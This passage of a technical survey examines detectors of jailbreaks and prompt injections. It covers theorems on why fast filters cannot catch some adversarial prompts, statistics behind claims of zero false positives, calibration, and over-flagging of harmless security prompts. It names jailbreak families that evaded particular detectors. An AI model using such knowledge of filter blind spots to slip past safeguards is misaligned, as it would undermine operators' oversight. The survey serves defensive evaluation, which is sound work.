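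The theorem starts with any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough, and any language model. It states that there exist a modified model and a source of adversarial prompts with these properties:

- On harmless prompts, the modified model almost always behaves exactly like the original.
- The adversarial prompts make the modified model respond almost exactly as the original would respond to a harmful request of the attacker's choice.
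- No filter that runs much faster than the modified model can tell the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones, except with a small advantage.

A filter's advantage is the difference between its detection rate and its FPR. If no fast filter has an advantage above δ, then for every fast filter

detection rate ≤ FPR + δ.

With an FPR of zero, the detection rate is at most δ. This is the total variation bound, but with the largest difference taken only over sets that a fast filter can recognise. A filter can block more adversarial prompts by also blocking more harmless ones, but once its detection rate exceeds its FPR by δ, each extra percentage point of detection raises the FPR by at least one point.

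In the formal theorem, δ is small but not zero. It shrinks as a fixed power of the security parameter λ, which sets the size of the puzzle. If δ were 1/√λ, for example, and λ were 10,000, a fast filter could catch at most 1% of these attacks with no false alarms and 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. (The theorem doesn't give the exact power, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

The attacks are hard to recognise only for a filter with limited computing time. The modified model responds differently to attacks and harmless prompts, so it must tell them apart almost every time. A filter with as much computing time as the model could do the same. Ball and colleagues doubt that this would help, because an operator would need a way to ensure that such a powerful filter was safe, and could then use the filter in place of the model.

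They use this argument against a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) to guard powerful AI agents with a separate "Scientist AI" that explains the world but pursues no goals. Bengio and colleagues had accepted that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. The remaining disagreement is whether the untrusted system is still worth running once a guard that capable exists.

### How far the filtering theorem reaches

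The theorem shows that some models have this weakness, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. In a later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) add that an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing its internals, so its filter should work for every model. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on one universal filter. But a company that screens prompts for its own model needs a filter only for that model, and the theorem doesn't show that any model in use has the weakness.

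The later version also argues that real filters are much weaker than the models they protect, comparing Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, to far larger models such as GPT-5. However, the theorem is about how running times grow as the puzzles get harder. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than a certain power of the puzzle's difficulty. A filter that always takes a tenth of the model's time doesn't meet that condition.

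Several other kinds of detector escape the theorem:

- A detector that reads the model's internals, as PIShield does, is outside its scope. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to those internals.
- The harmless prompts must be varied. If an application accepts only 50 fixed commands, a filter can block everything else and never raise a false alarm.
- The theorem concerns one specially made source of attacks. A fast filter may still catch most of the jailbreaks that people actually send.

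Two further theorems cover slower filters. They apply to every filter that runs in polynomial time, as practically all usable algorithms do, and they need weaker cryptographic assumptions. But they also require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

Filters that read the model's output have more information, and Ball and colleagues point out that they are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters therefore concerns harm that is hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. It shows that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient output filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Measuring harm in this theorem can take far more computation than running either the model or the filter, much as the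 effects of a plan may emerge only after someone carries it out.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) builds on this work and argues that the gap in computing power between filters and models causes many jailbreak-like failures. This claim is broader than the theorem supports. The theorem proves that an attacker can exploit the gap, but ordinary jailbreaks may instead succeed because the filter's training data contained nothing like them.

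### Detecting altered images and labelling them correctly

Researchers who could not build image classifiers that withstand adversarial examples often tried to detect the altered images instead, which seemed easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are almost equally hard if computing time doesn't matter.

His detector is a classifier that can also reject an image instead of labelling it. The proof needs a measure of distance between images, such as the largest change to any pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. The detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and every altered version within ε is either labelled correctly or rejected. Rejecting the original counts as a failure, so false alarms reduce the detector's robust accuracy, which is the share of images on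 which it is robust.

Suppose that a detector is robust on a photograph of a cat for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and that an attacker has changed the photograph by at most 4. Tramèr builds a classifier from the detector that handles the altered photograph as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the altered photograph, return its label.
2. If it rejects the photograph, search all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
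3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original photograph, which is within 4 levels of the altered one. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within 4 levels of the altered photograph, so it is at most 8 levels from the original. Within that distance, the detector labels every image it accepts as a cat, so the answer is correct whichever image the search finds.

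In general, a detector that is robust at distance ε yields a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as many images. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because of the size of its search. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and changing each by up to 4 levels gives as many as 9³⁰⁷² images. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the leading training method already classifies every altered training image correctly but still fails on many new ones. He therefore considers a claim of very robust detection as surprising as a claim of equally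 robust classification at half the distance.

### What the published detectors implied

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For those that reported error rates, he used the estimate

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − FPR − miss rate − ordinary classification error.

A CIFAR-10 detector with no false alarms, no missed attacks of up to 8 levels, and an ordinary classification error of 5% would imply a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4 levels. The best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. If the detector had no false alarms but missed half the attacks, the implied accuracy would be only 45%, which is unremarkable. A zero FPR is therefore suspicious when it is claimed together with a very high detection rate against every possible alteration, but not on its own.

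Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. One by Miller and colleagues (2019) implied a robust accuracy of 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier at the same distance. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) claimed that their detector withstood changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn a 3 into an 8.

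These results arose mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. Tramèr treated the reported rates as worst-case claims, which are stricter than what some of the experiments had measured. His suspicion was still reasonable, because researchers had already broken several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

Defences with mathematical guarantees fit his result closely. The best such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4 levels, and a detector had 37% at 8 levels.

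Detection can therefore still protect at twice the distance. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. But this method produces many false alarms. If the classifier has a robust accuracy of 79%, the detector rejects or mislabels 21% of unaltered images.

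The result doesn't apply to detectors of fixed attacks, or to attacks without a suitable measure of distance. Tramèr gives the example of stickers that an attacker places in a scene. The usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't behave like a distance. The result also doesn't transfer easily to jailbreaks, because their writers can change as much of the text as they like and there is no original label to recover.

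*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) reported that rejection helped in experiments when combined with transduction, in which a model also learns from the test inputs before labeling them. This doesn't contradict Tramèr's result, which concerns rejection alone.

### Cohen's argument about computer viruses

An older result concerns programs that can run the detector themselves. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) argued that no program can always decide correctly whether another program is a virus. He repeated the argument in a journal article, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), which defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered.

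Suppose a virus detector is always right. An attacker can write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus". If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so the answer is a false alarm. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects others, so the answer is a miss. Both answers contradict the assumption that the detector is always right. The only other possibility is that the detector never answers.

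The argument rules out a detector that is right about every program, but a detector can still avoid false alarms entirely. For example, one could run each program in isolation for one minute and flag it only if it infects another program in that time. It would never flag a program that can't infect others, so all its errors would be misses. When tested, the attacker's program would start by running the detector on itself, and the minute would end before that run finished. The detector would label it "not a virus", and the program would then infect others once it ran outside the test.

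Cohen also wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme". His example virus marks infected files with 1234567 on the first line, so a detector can look for that number, but an attacker can then change the mark to 123456. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) qualified Cohen's statement by showing that, for some viruses that change form as they spread, no detector can give an answer for every program and flag all the infected ones without flagging any others.

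Cohen suggested flagging behaviour that is rare in normal use, and accepting some false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses. He warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly concluded that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that developers should aim for solutions that work well in practice.

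Cohen's argument has less force for a chatbot than for programs in general. If the model's replies have a maximum length, an operator can always find out what a prompt does by running the model and reading the reply before anyone acts on it. The obstacles are the computation this requires and the difficulty of judging the reply. The argument applies more directly to an agent that writes and runs programs, because a detector would have to predict what those programs will do.

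## What a test with no false positives proves

A detector that flags none of the harmless inputs in a test may still have a false-positive rate (FPR) above zero, because a small test will often contain none of the rare inputs that trigger a false alarm. The result does set an upper limit on the likely rate, and that limit depends on how many harmless inputs the test included.

Suppose that the true FPR is *f* and that the tester draws *n* harmless inputs independently from the traffic of interest. The detector passes each one with probability 1 − *f*, so it passes all of them with probability

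(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With an FPR of 1%, a detector has a 67% chance of passing 40 harmless inputs in a row, so a clean result on 40 inputs is hardly evidence against a rate of 1%. With an FPR of 10%, the chance is only 1.5%. By convention, testers rule out every rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

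This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The 95% means that if any detector were tested repeatedly, bounds calculated this way would fall below its true FPR at most 5% of the time.

When *f* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *f* is about −*f*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Harmless inputs, none flagged | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
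|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 460 | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The bound is above zero for every *n*, so no finite test can prove that the FPR is zero. After 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms, the detector could still raise 100 false alarms per million harmless inputs. Lowering the bound to one per million takes about three million harmless inputs, again with no false alarms.

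Larger tests have found false-positive rates so low that a short test would probably have missed them. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, attached four small networks to the inner layers of an image classifier to detect adversarial examples. They trained versions for different attacks, tested them on 10,000 unaltered images from each of two datasets, and counted between 2 and 12 false positives per 10,000 images (0.02% to 0.12%). In a test of 460 images, the chance of seeing no false positives would have been 91% for the version with the lowest rate and 58% for the version with the highest.

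### SALLIE's zero on 460 images

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) reported zero false positives on 460 harmless image inputs. The method detects jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images from the activations of an open model. At each of several layers, it finds the stored training examples whose activations are most similar to the new input's and calculates the share that are attacks. Its score is the average of these shares.

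The researchers gave an upper bound of 0.80% for the FPR on images, higher than the 0.65% in the table above. They used a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper end is therefore

1 − 0.025^(1/460) = 0.80%.

When the count is zero, the lower end of the interval is also zero and cannot exceed the true rate, so only the 2.5% chance of error at the upper end matters. The 0.80% figure is therefore a one-sided bound with 97.5% confidence. Both bounds are correct, but anyone comparing two papers should use the same one for both.

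SALLIE's detection rate at zero false positives varied greatly with the underlying model and its settings. Azov and colleagues either tuned only the threshold for each model or tuned the layers and other settings too. They did this tuning on separate validation data, then tested on the 460 harmless images and 646 attacks.

| Model | Settings tuned | Harmless images flagged, of 460 | Attacks missed, of 646 |
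|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Threshold only | 0 | 16 (2.5%) |
| Gemma-3 | All | 0 | 189 (29%) |
| Gemma-3 | Threshold only | 0 | 294 (46%) |
| SmolVLM2 | All | 0 | 464 (72%) |
| SmolVLM2 | Threshold only | 1 | 499 (77%) |
| Gemma-4 | Threshold only | 3 | 23 (3.6%) |
| Phi-3.5 | All | 49 | 0 |

The first four rows have the same upper bound on the FPR, although the number of missed attacks ranges from 16 to 464. With all settings tuned, Gemma-3 missed 189 attacks, including all 140 from one source, a set of injections that the researchers had turned into pictures of text.

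A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, also had no false positives on these 460 inputs, so its FPR has the same upper bound of 0.65%. But it missed all 646 attacks because it checks only the text that accompanies an image, and the attacks were in the images.

A single false alarm raises the bound less than the contrast between "zero" and "not zero" might suggest. SmolVLM2 had one in 460, which gives a one-sided bound of 1.03%. Gemma-4 had three false alarms but missed far fewer attacks than three of the four models that had none, and many operators would prefer it to those three.

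### Other published zeros

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tested SkillFortify, a scanner for "skills", which are packages that give an AI agent new abilities. SkillFortify flagged none of 270 harmless skills and missed 20 of 270 malicious ones. The paper gives a two-sided interval with an upper limit of 1.4% for the false-positive rate; the one-sided bound is 1.1%. It also warns that the harmless skills were generated to contain no malicious behaviour, whereas real ones routinely run other programs and connect to the network. A finding counted as a flag only if SkillFortify rated its severity as medium or higher, so the harmless skills may still have triggered milder warnings.

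*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which the detector flagged none of 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection of prompts containing words that often trigger injection detectors. With 95% confidence, this result puts the false-positive rate below about 2.6%. The detector's training data included other NotInject prompts, and a version trained without them flagged 6 of the 113. The version that flagged none had an average F1 of only 0.451, which would mean a detection rate of about 29% if all its flags were correct.

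In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on agents with a narrow purpose. One agent, LineMonitor, watches a simulated factory and may answer only requests to read data. DataSentinel, a detector that checks whether an input stops a language model from repeating a secret key, flagged none of about 300 harmless LineMonitor queries, which puts an upper bound of 1.0% on its false-positive rate. It missed between 50% and 90% of the attacks, depending on the method. It also had zero false positives for only some agents, and on a recipe assistant it flagged about 40% of harmless queries.

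In the largest of these tests, Liu ran the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model on 1,533 harmless τ-bench outputs. One false alarm would have rounded to 0.1%, so the reported 0.0% means there were none.

| Detector | Harmless inputs, none flagged | One-sided 95% bound | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), τ-bench | 1,533 | 0.20% | At least 39% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5, threshold only | 460 | 0.65% | 2.5% |
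| DataSentinel, LineMonitor | About 300 | 1.0% | 50–90% |
| SkillFortify | 270 | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| Email detector, NotInject | 113 | 2.6% | Not stated (F1 of 0.451) |

None of these tests is large enough to show an FPR as low as 0.1%, the level at which both Jacob and colleagues and Piet and colleagues measure detection. Showing this would take about 3,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm. The bounds in the table assume independent inputs, which is doubtful for several of the tests.

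A low FPR needs the same scrutiny as an FPR of zero. *SkillGate* (2026) compares its detector of malicious skill files with a rival that raised 11 false alarms on 1,500 harmless files, an FPR of 0.73%. The rival flagged only 38 files in the whole test, and the paper attributes the low FPR to "a detector that rarely fires".

### Setting the threshold at the highest harmless score

So far the threshold has been fixed before the test, but an operator can also use harmless inputs to choose it. Suppose the operator scores *n* harmless inputs, called the calibration set, and sets the threshold at the highest score. The detector then flags a new harmless input only if its score is higher than all *n* calibration scores.

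If the new input comes from the same source, any of the *n* + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that it is the new one, and therefore the expected FPR, is

1 / (*n* + 1).

(Ties can only make it lower.) An expected FPR of 0.01% therefore takes 9,999 calibration inputs.

That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Any particular set gives one threshold, whose true FPR may be higher or lower. The true FPR exceeds *f* when none of the *n* calibration inputs come from the highest-scoring fraction *f* of harmless traffic, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The true FPR therefore follows a Beta(1, *n*) distribution, exactly so if no scores tie. This distribution has an average of 1/(*n* + 1) and a long upper tail.

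With 9,999 calibration inputs, the true FPR has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.01% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold has an FPR of at most 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. This is about three times as many inputs because the claim is about one particular threshold rather than an average over many.

A threshold set at the highest calibration score is also unlikely to stay free of false alarms for long. With *n* calibration inputs, it produces no false alarms on the next *m* harmless inputs only if the highest of all *n* + *m* scores is in the calibration set, which has a probability of *n*/(*n* + *m*). With 10,000 calibration inputs and a million new harmless inputs, that probability is about 1%.

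Operators often allow a few calibration inputs above the threshold to catch more attacks. If *k* of the *n* calibration inputs are above it, the expected FPR is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Wang and colleagues set the threshold of their own detector, PVDetector, to flag at most 1% of 100 harmless queries. If it flagged one, the expected FPR is 2/101, or about 2%. Across seven combinations of agent and language model, the FPR on test queries ranged from 0.34% to 3.67% and averaged 1.7%. Even the highest of these is unremarkable, because a threshold set this way has about an 11% chance of a true FPR above 3.67%.

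In one test, SALLIE flagged more images than chance can explain. Azov and colleagues required a false-positive rate (FPR) of at most 0.1% on their validation data, which included 1,000 harmless images, so at most one of those images could score above the threshold. If the test images were like the validation images, the expected FPR would be about 0.2%. With all settings tuned on Phi-3.5, SALLIE flagged 49 of the 460 test images, or 10.7%. The two sets of images came from different collections, so they may not be alike.

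### Conformal calibration and a guarantee of zero

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for making predictions with a guaranteed error rate, extends this calculation to any target rate. For each new input, the detector calculates

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1).

It flags the input if *p* is at most the target rate α. With 9,999 calibration inputs and a target of 0.1%, it flags an input when no more than nine calibration inputs score at least as high. With a target of 0.01%, it flags only an input that scores higher than all of them.

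The chance that this rule flags a new harmless input is at most α if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but real traffic may not, since what harmless users send can change after calibration. The guarantee doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or the detector to be accurate. It holds even for a detector that assigns random scores, which catches attacks no more often than it flags harmless inputs.

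Exchangeability also fails if the detector was trained on the calibration inputs, because it can learn to give those particular harmless inputs low scores. In their comparison with SALLIE, Azov and colleagues trained their version of PIShield and set its threshold on the same validation data. The FPR was within the 0.1% limit on that data but was 100% on the test data, for both text and images. Differences between the two datasets probably also contributed.

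The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). If the target is lower than that, the detector never flags anything. With 5,000 calibration inputs, for example, *p* can't fall below about 0.02%, so a detector with a target of 0.01% never flags an input. The smallest *p* is above zero for every *n*, so a detector with a guaranteed FPR of zero never flags anything either.

A different method of calibration wouldn't get around this. Suppose a detector flags a particular text. Harmless users might send that text once in a billion requests, and a calibration set of 10,000 requests would almost certainly not include it. Because the calibration data can't rule out such harmless use, a detector guaranteed to have no false positives on every kind of harmless traffic can't flag the text. An operator can promise zero false positives only with knowledge from outside the calibration data, such as a fixed list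 of the commands that an application accepts.

The guarantee also applies to harmless inputs as a whole, not to each group of users. If security researchers send 1% of the harmless requests and receive all the false alarms, an overall FPR of 0.01% means an FPR of 1% for them.

### What invalidates the bound

A tester can get zero false positives from any detector by raising the threshold until the last false alarm disappears. If the tester adjusted only that threshold, the upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) on the false-positive rate still holds, because the true rate at a threshold set to the highest clean score follows a Beta(1, *n*) distribution. But a second test of the same size would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm at that threshold.

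The bound fails when the tester uses the test data to set several thresholds. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless inputs, 100 from each of ten kinds that are equally common in traffic, and the tester sets the threshold for each kind at its highest score. The test then shows no false positives, which would suggest an upper bound of 0.3% on the false-positive rate. But each threshold is based on only 100 inputs, so the expected rate on new inputs is 1/101, or about 1%.

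Choosing among detectors or settings after seeing the test results has a similar effect. The SALLIE table lists seven combinations of model and tuning, so a reader who picks the best has seven chances of finding a zero by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by seven, which raises the bound for 460 images from 0.65% to 1.07%.

Near-duplicate inputs provide less evidence than their number suggests. Prompt Guard 2's smaller version also flagged none of 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo, which would give a bound of 0.88% if the outputs were independent. However, Liu obtained them from only 97 tasks, and outputs from the same task can be similar. If all outputs from a task received the same verdict, the test would contain only 97 independent results and the bound would be 3.0%. The correct bound is probably between these two figures.

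Liu calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test results. This doesn't work when the results contain no false alarms, because the new samples can't contain any either and the interval runs from zero to zero.

Test inputs written by a language model can also be too similar to one another. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write the harmless queries for each of their agents. The examples for the recipe assistant include requests for egg fried rice "like in Chinese restaurants" and for chicken tikka masala "like in Indian restaurants". A detector that passes one of these will almost certainly pass the other.

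Wrong labels can hide enough false positives that the false-positive rate (FPR) exceeds the bound. Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 inputs labelled harmless, which gives a bound of 0.3%, but also flags five harmless inputs mislabelled as attacks. With correct labels, the FPR is 5 in 1,005, or about 0.5%. This mistake is likely because detectors often flag the harmless inputs that people mistake for attacks. Attacks labelled as harmless raise the measured FPR, because each one the detector catches counts as a false positive.

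Removing difficult inputs from the test weakens the result in a similar way, even if every remaining label is correct. Wang and colleagues kept only the harmless queries that the agent agreed to answer. On one of the three language models, the recipe assistant accepted just 79% of the 500 queries. The other 21% were legitimate questions that the model had treated as out of bounds, and PVDetector looks for signs in the model's activations that a query is out of bounds. Its FPR on all harmless queries could therefore be considerably higher than the reported one.

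### Estimating tiny rates from flagged traffic

An operator with millions of requests can measure an FPR far below 0.01% without labelling millions of inputs. Every false positive is among the flagged inputs, so reviewers need to look only at those. If *F* is the flag rate, *h* the share of reviewed flags that turn out to be harmless, and *a* the share of traffic that consists of attacks, then

FPR = *Fh* / (1 − *a*).

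The operator doesn't know *a*, but if attacks are rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the FPR is about *Fh*.

For example, suppose a detector flags 500 of 10 million requests, a flag rate of 0.005%. Reviewers examine 200 randomly chosen flags and judge 120 (60%) harmless. The estimated FPR is 60% of 0.005%, or 0.003%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.0027% to 0.0033%. If the reviewers had instead examined 100,000 requests chosen at random from all traffic, they would have found only about three false positives.

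The rule of three also applies to reviewed flags. If all 200 flags had been real attacks, the share of harmless flags would be at most 1.5% with 95% confidence, and the FPR would be less than one in a million.

*MalTool* (2026) describes a review of this kind, but it covered a fixed collection of tools for AI agents rather than live traffic. Several scanners had flagged many real-world tools that the researchers presumed to be harmless. Two of the researchers each inspected the code and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen tools that one scanner had flagged, and they found no explicit malicious behaviour. By the rule of three, at most 1.5% of that scanner's flags on the collection were correct, with about 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any malicious tool, but they could have overlooked well-hidden code. The paper concludes only that many of the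 flags were false.

Reviewers' mistakes limit how small a rate this method can measure. If all 500 flags in the invented example were real attacks and reviewers wrongly judged 5% of them to be harmless, the estimated FPR would be 0.00025% instead of zero. Repeated requests also distort the count, because when the detector blocks a harmless request, the user may reword it several times and trigger a new flag each time. Operators can avoid these retries by running the detector on live traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic has done with some of its classifiers.

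Reviewing flagged requests can't measure the detection rate, because the missed attacks are among the requests that nobody reviews. In the invented example, the detector caught about 200 attacks in the 10 million requests. It could have missed 20 more or 20,000, and the estimated FPR would be almost the same.

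## False positives on harmless inputs unlike the test data

A threshold gives the false-positive rate (FPR) an operator expects only on harmless inputs like those used to set it. Shire and Kim built a keyword filter that looks for phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. On a test of ordinary prompts, it flagged none of the 1,848 harmless ones, which puts its FPR on such prompts below 0.16% with 95% confidence. On 1,472 harmless prompts about security and AI systems, it flagged 337, or 22.9%. The bound of 0.16% is still correct, but it requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the test inputs, and these weren't. (The filter was also nearly useless, since it caught only 3.5% of the attacks.)

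A threshold set for a 5% FPR flags more than 5% of new harmless inputs if they tend to score higher than the calibration inputs. Suppose the calibration scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new harmless scores follow an equally wide bell curve with a higher mean.

| FPR on the calibration traffic | FPR if the mean rises by 0.5 | FPR if the mean rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
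| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 0.33% |

When the mean rises, the FPR grows by the largest factor at the strictest thresholds. A rise of 1 multiplies an FPR of 5% by about five and an FPR of 0.01% by about 33. A threshold set at the highest of 10,000 calibration scores, which gives no false alarms on the calibration set, is about as strict as the one in the last row.

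### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect on jailbreak detectors. They tested four that read a model's internals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts.
- GradSafe does the same with gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its parameters.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
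- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations.

For comparison, they added a filter that flags prompts containing improbable stretches of text. They ran all five with four open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve jailbreak families.

The researchers first set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of clean, purpose-written instructions. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The researchers then set new thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The last two columns of the table below give the average detection rate over the twelve families on Llama 3.

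| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold, four models | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Improbable-text filter | 12.2–17.4% | 28.6% | 23.3% |

The new thresholds brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its detection rate on Llama 3 fell by 19 percentage points. Part of its earlier, higher detection rate had come from running the detector at more than twice the intended FPR.

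Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely produce an FPR above about 9%, and most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. MTK had a lower FPR when they calibrated it on equally few ToxicChat prompts, so the small number of prompts didn't cause the high FPRs. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds gave an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations.

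Part of the explanation is that MTK and the linear probe use Dolly prompts as their examples of harmless text. Other Dolly prompts resemble those examples and score low, which puts the threshold too low for other harmless inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the improbable-text filter uses no such examples and still produced too many false positives on all four models.

Even with the right FPR, MTK missed nearly all attacks from some families despite a high AUROC on them. On Llama 3, it caught one of 500 jailbreaks from the SAA suffix family, although its AUROC was 0.918. On Llama 2, it caught 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu, with an AUROC of 0.902. On Mistral, it caught every SAA jailbreak but only 10.8% of those from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family with an AUROC of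 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

The researchers tried to improve MTK's detection of SAA by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts like those of SAA, then resetting the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a missed attack can thus make a detector worse at a fixed FPR, so an operator has to test every family again afterward.

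The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current, much larger models. For some detectors and models, no official version existed, so the researchers adapted one. They also replayed published jailbreaks instead of letting an attacker adapt to the detector. This makes the detection rates optimistic but doesn't affect the FPRs, which involve no attacker.

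### Attack vocabulary in harmless text

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words or phrases common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts built to measure it. Its creators ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless prompts. Words that ranked much higher among the injections became candidate trigger words. The creators removed those chosen by mistake, then had language models write harmless prompts containing the rest.

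*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives results for harmless prompts with one, two and three trigger words, 113 of each. The safety classifier Granite flagged 2 of the prompts with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, flagged none of those with one and 4 of those with three. ShieldGemma and the paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 prompts, which would put each one's false-positive rate on similar prompts below 0.88% if the prompts were independent. Both models judge whether content is unsafe in general, so their zeros may partly reflect low sensitivity to injections.

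NotInject may also be too easy. Shire and Kim note that its creators expected it to underestimate over-defence on realistic prompts. Their own benchmark, PIDS-Bench, includes 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections, mostly of chatbot conversations, and another 600 that they had written. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

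They then trained three injection detectors on about 27,000 other prompts. The best detector had an F1 of 0.988 and an FPR of 1.2% on an ordinary test. At the same threshold, it flagged 31.4% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48.1% of the purpose-written ones. Changing the threshold helped little. When the researchers required an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test, the lowest FPR they could reach on the public prompts averaged 22.6%. In one training run, 32.1% of all the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower, so few of the false alarms had intermediate scores.

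An obvious remedy is to train the detector on harmless prompts of this kind. Shire and Kim added 419 purpose-written ones to the training data, none of them from the test:

| Harmless prompts | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

The detector had learned to accept the style of the added prompts, but adding 419 instead of 100 made no clear difference on prompts in other styles. A developer who tested only on purpose-written prompts would have wrongly concluded the problem was solved. The researchers didn't test whether training on prompts from the public collections would help.

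They warn that these rates are for deliberately difficult prompts, not for an operator's traffic. The overall FPR is an average of the rates for different kinds of harmless input, weighted by how common each kind is. If 1% of harmless requests resembled the public prompts in the table, the overall FPR would be at least about 0.31%, three times a limit of 0.1%. On a platform for security researchers, where such requests might be half of all traffic, the overall FPR would be at least 15%.

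A change of subject can raise the FPR too. A simple word-frequency detector in the same study flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts but 25.2% of 250 harmless legal texts from European Court of Human Rights cases.

### Harmless requests in jailbreak form

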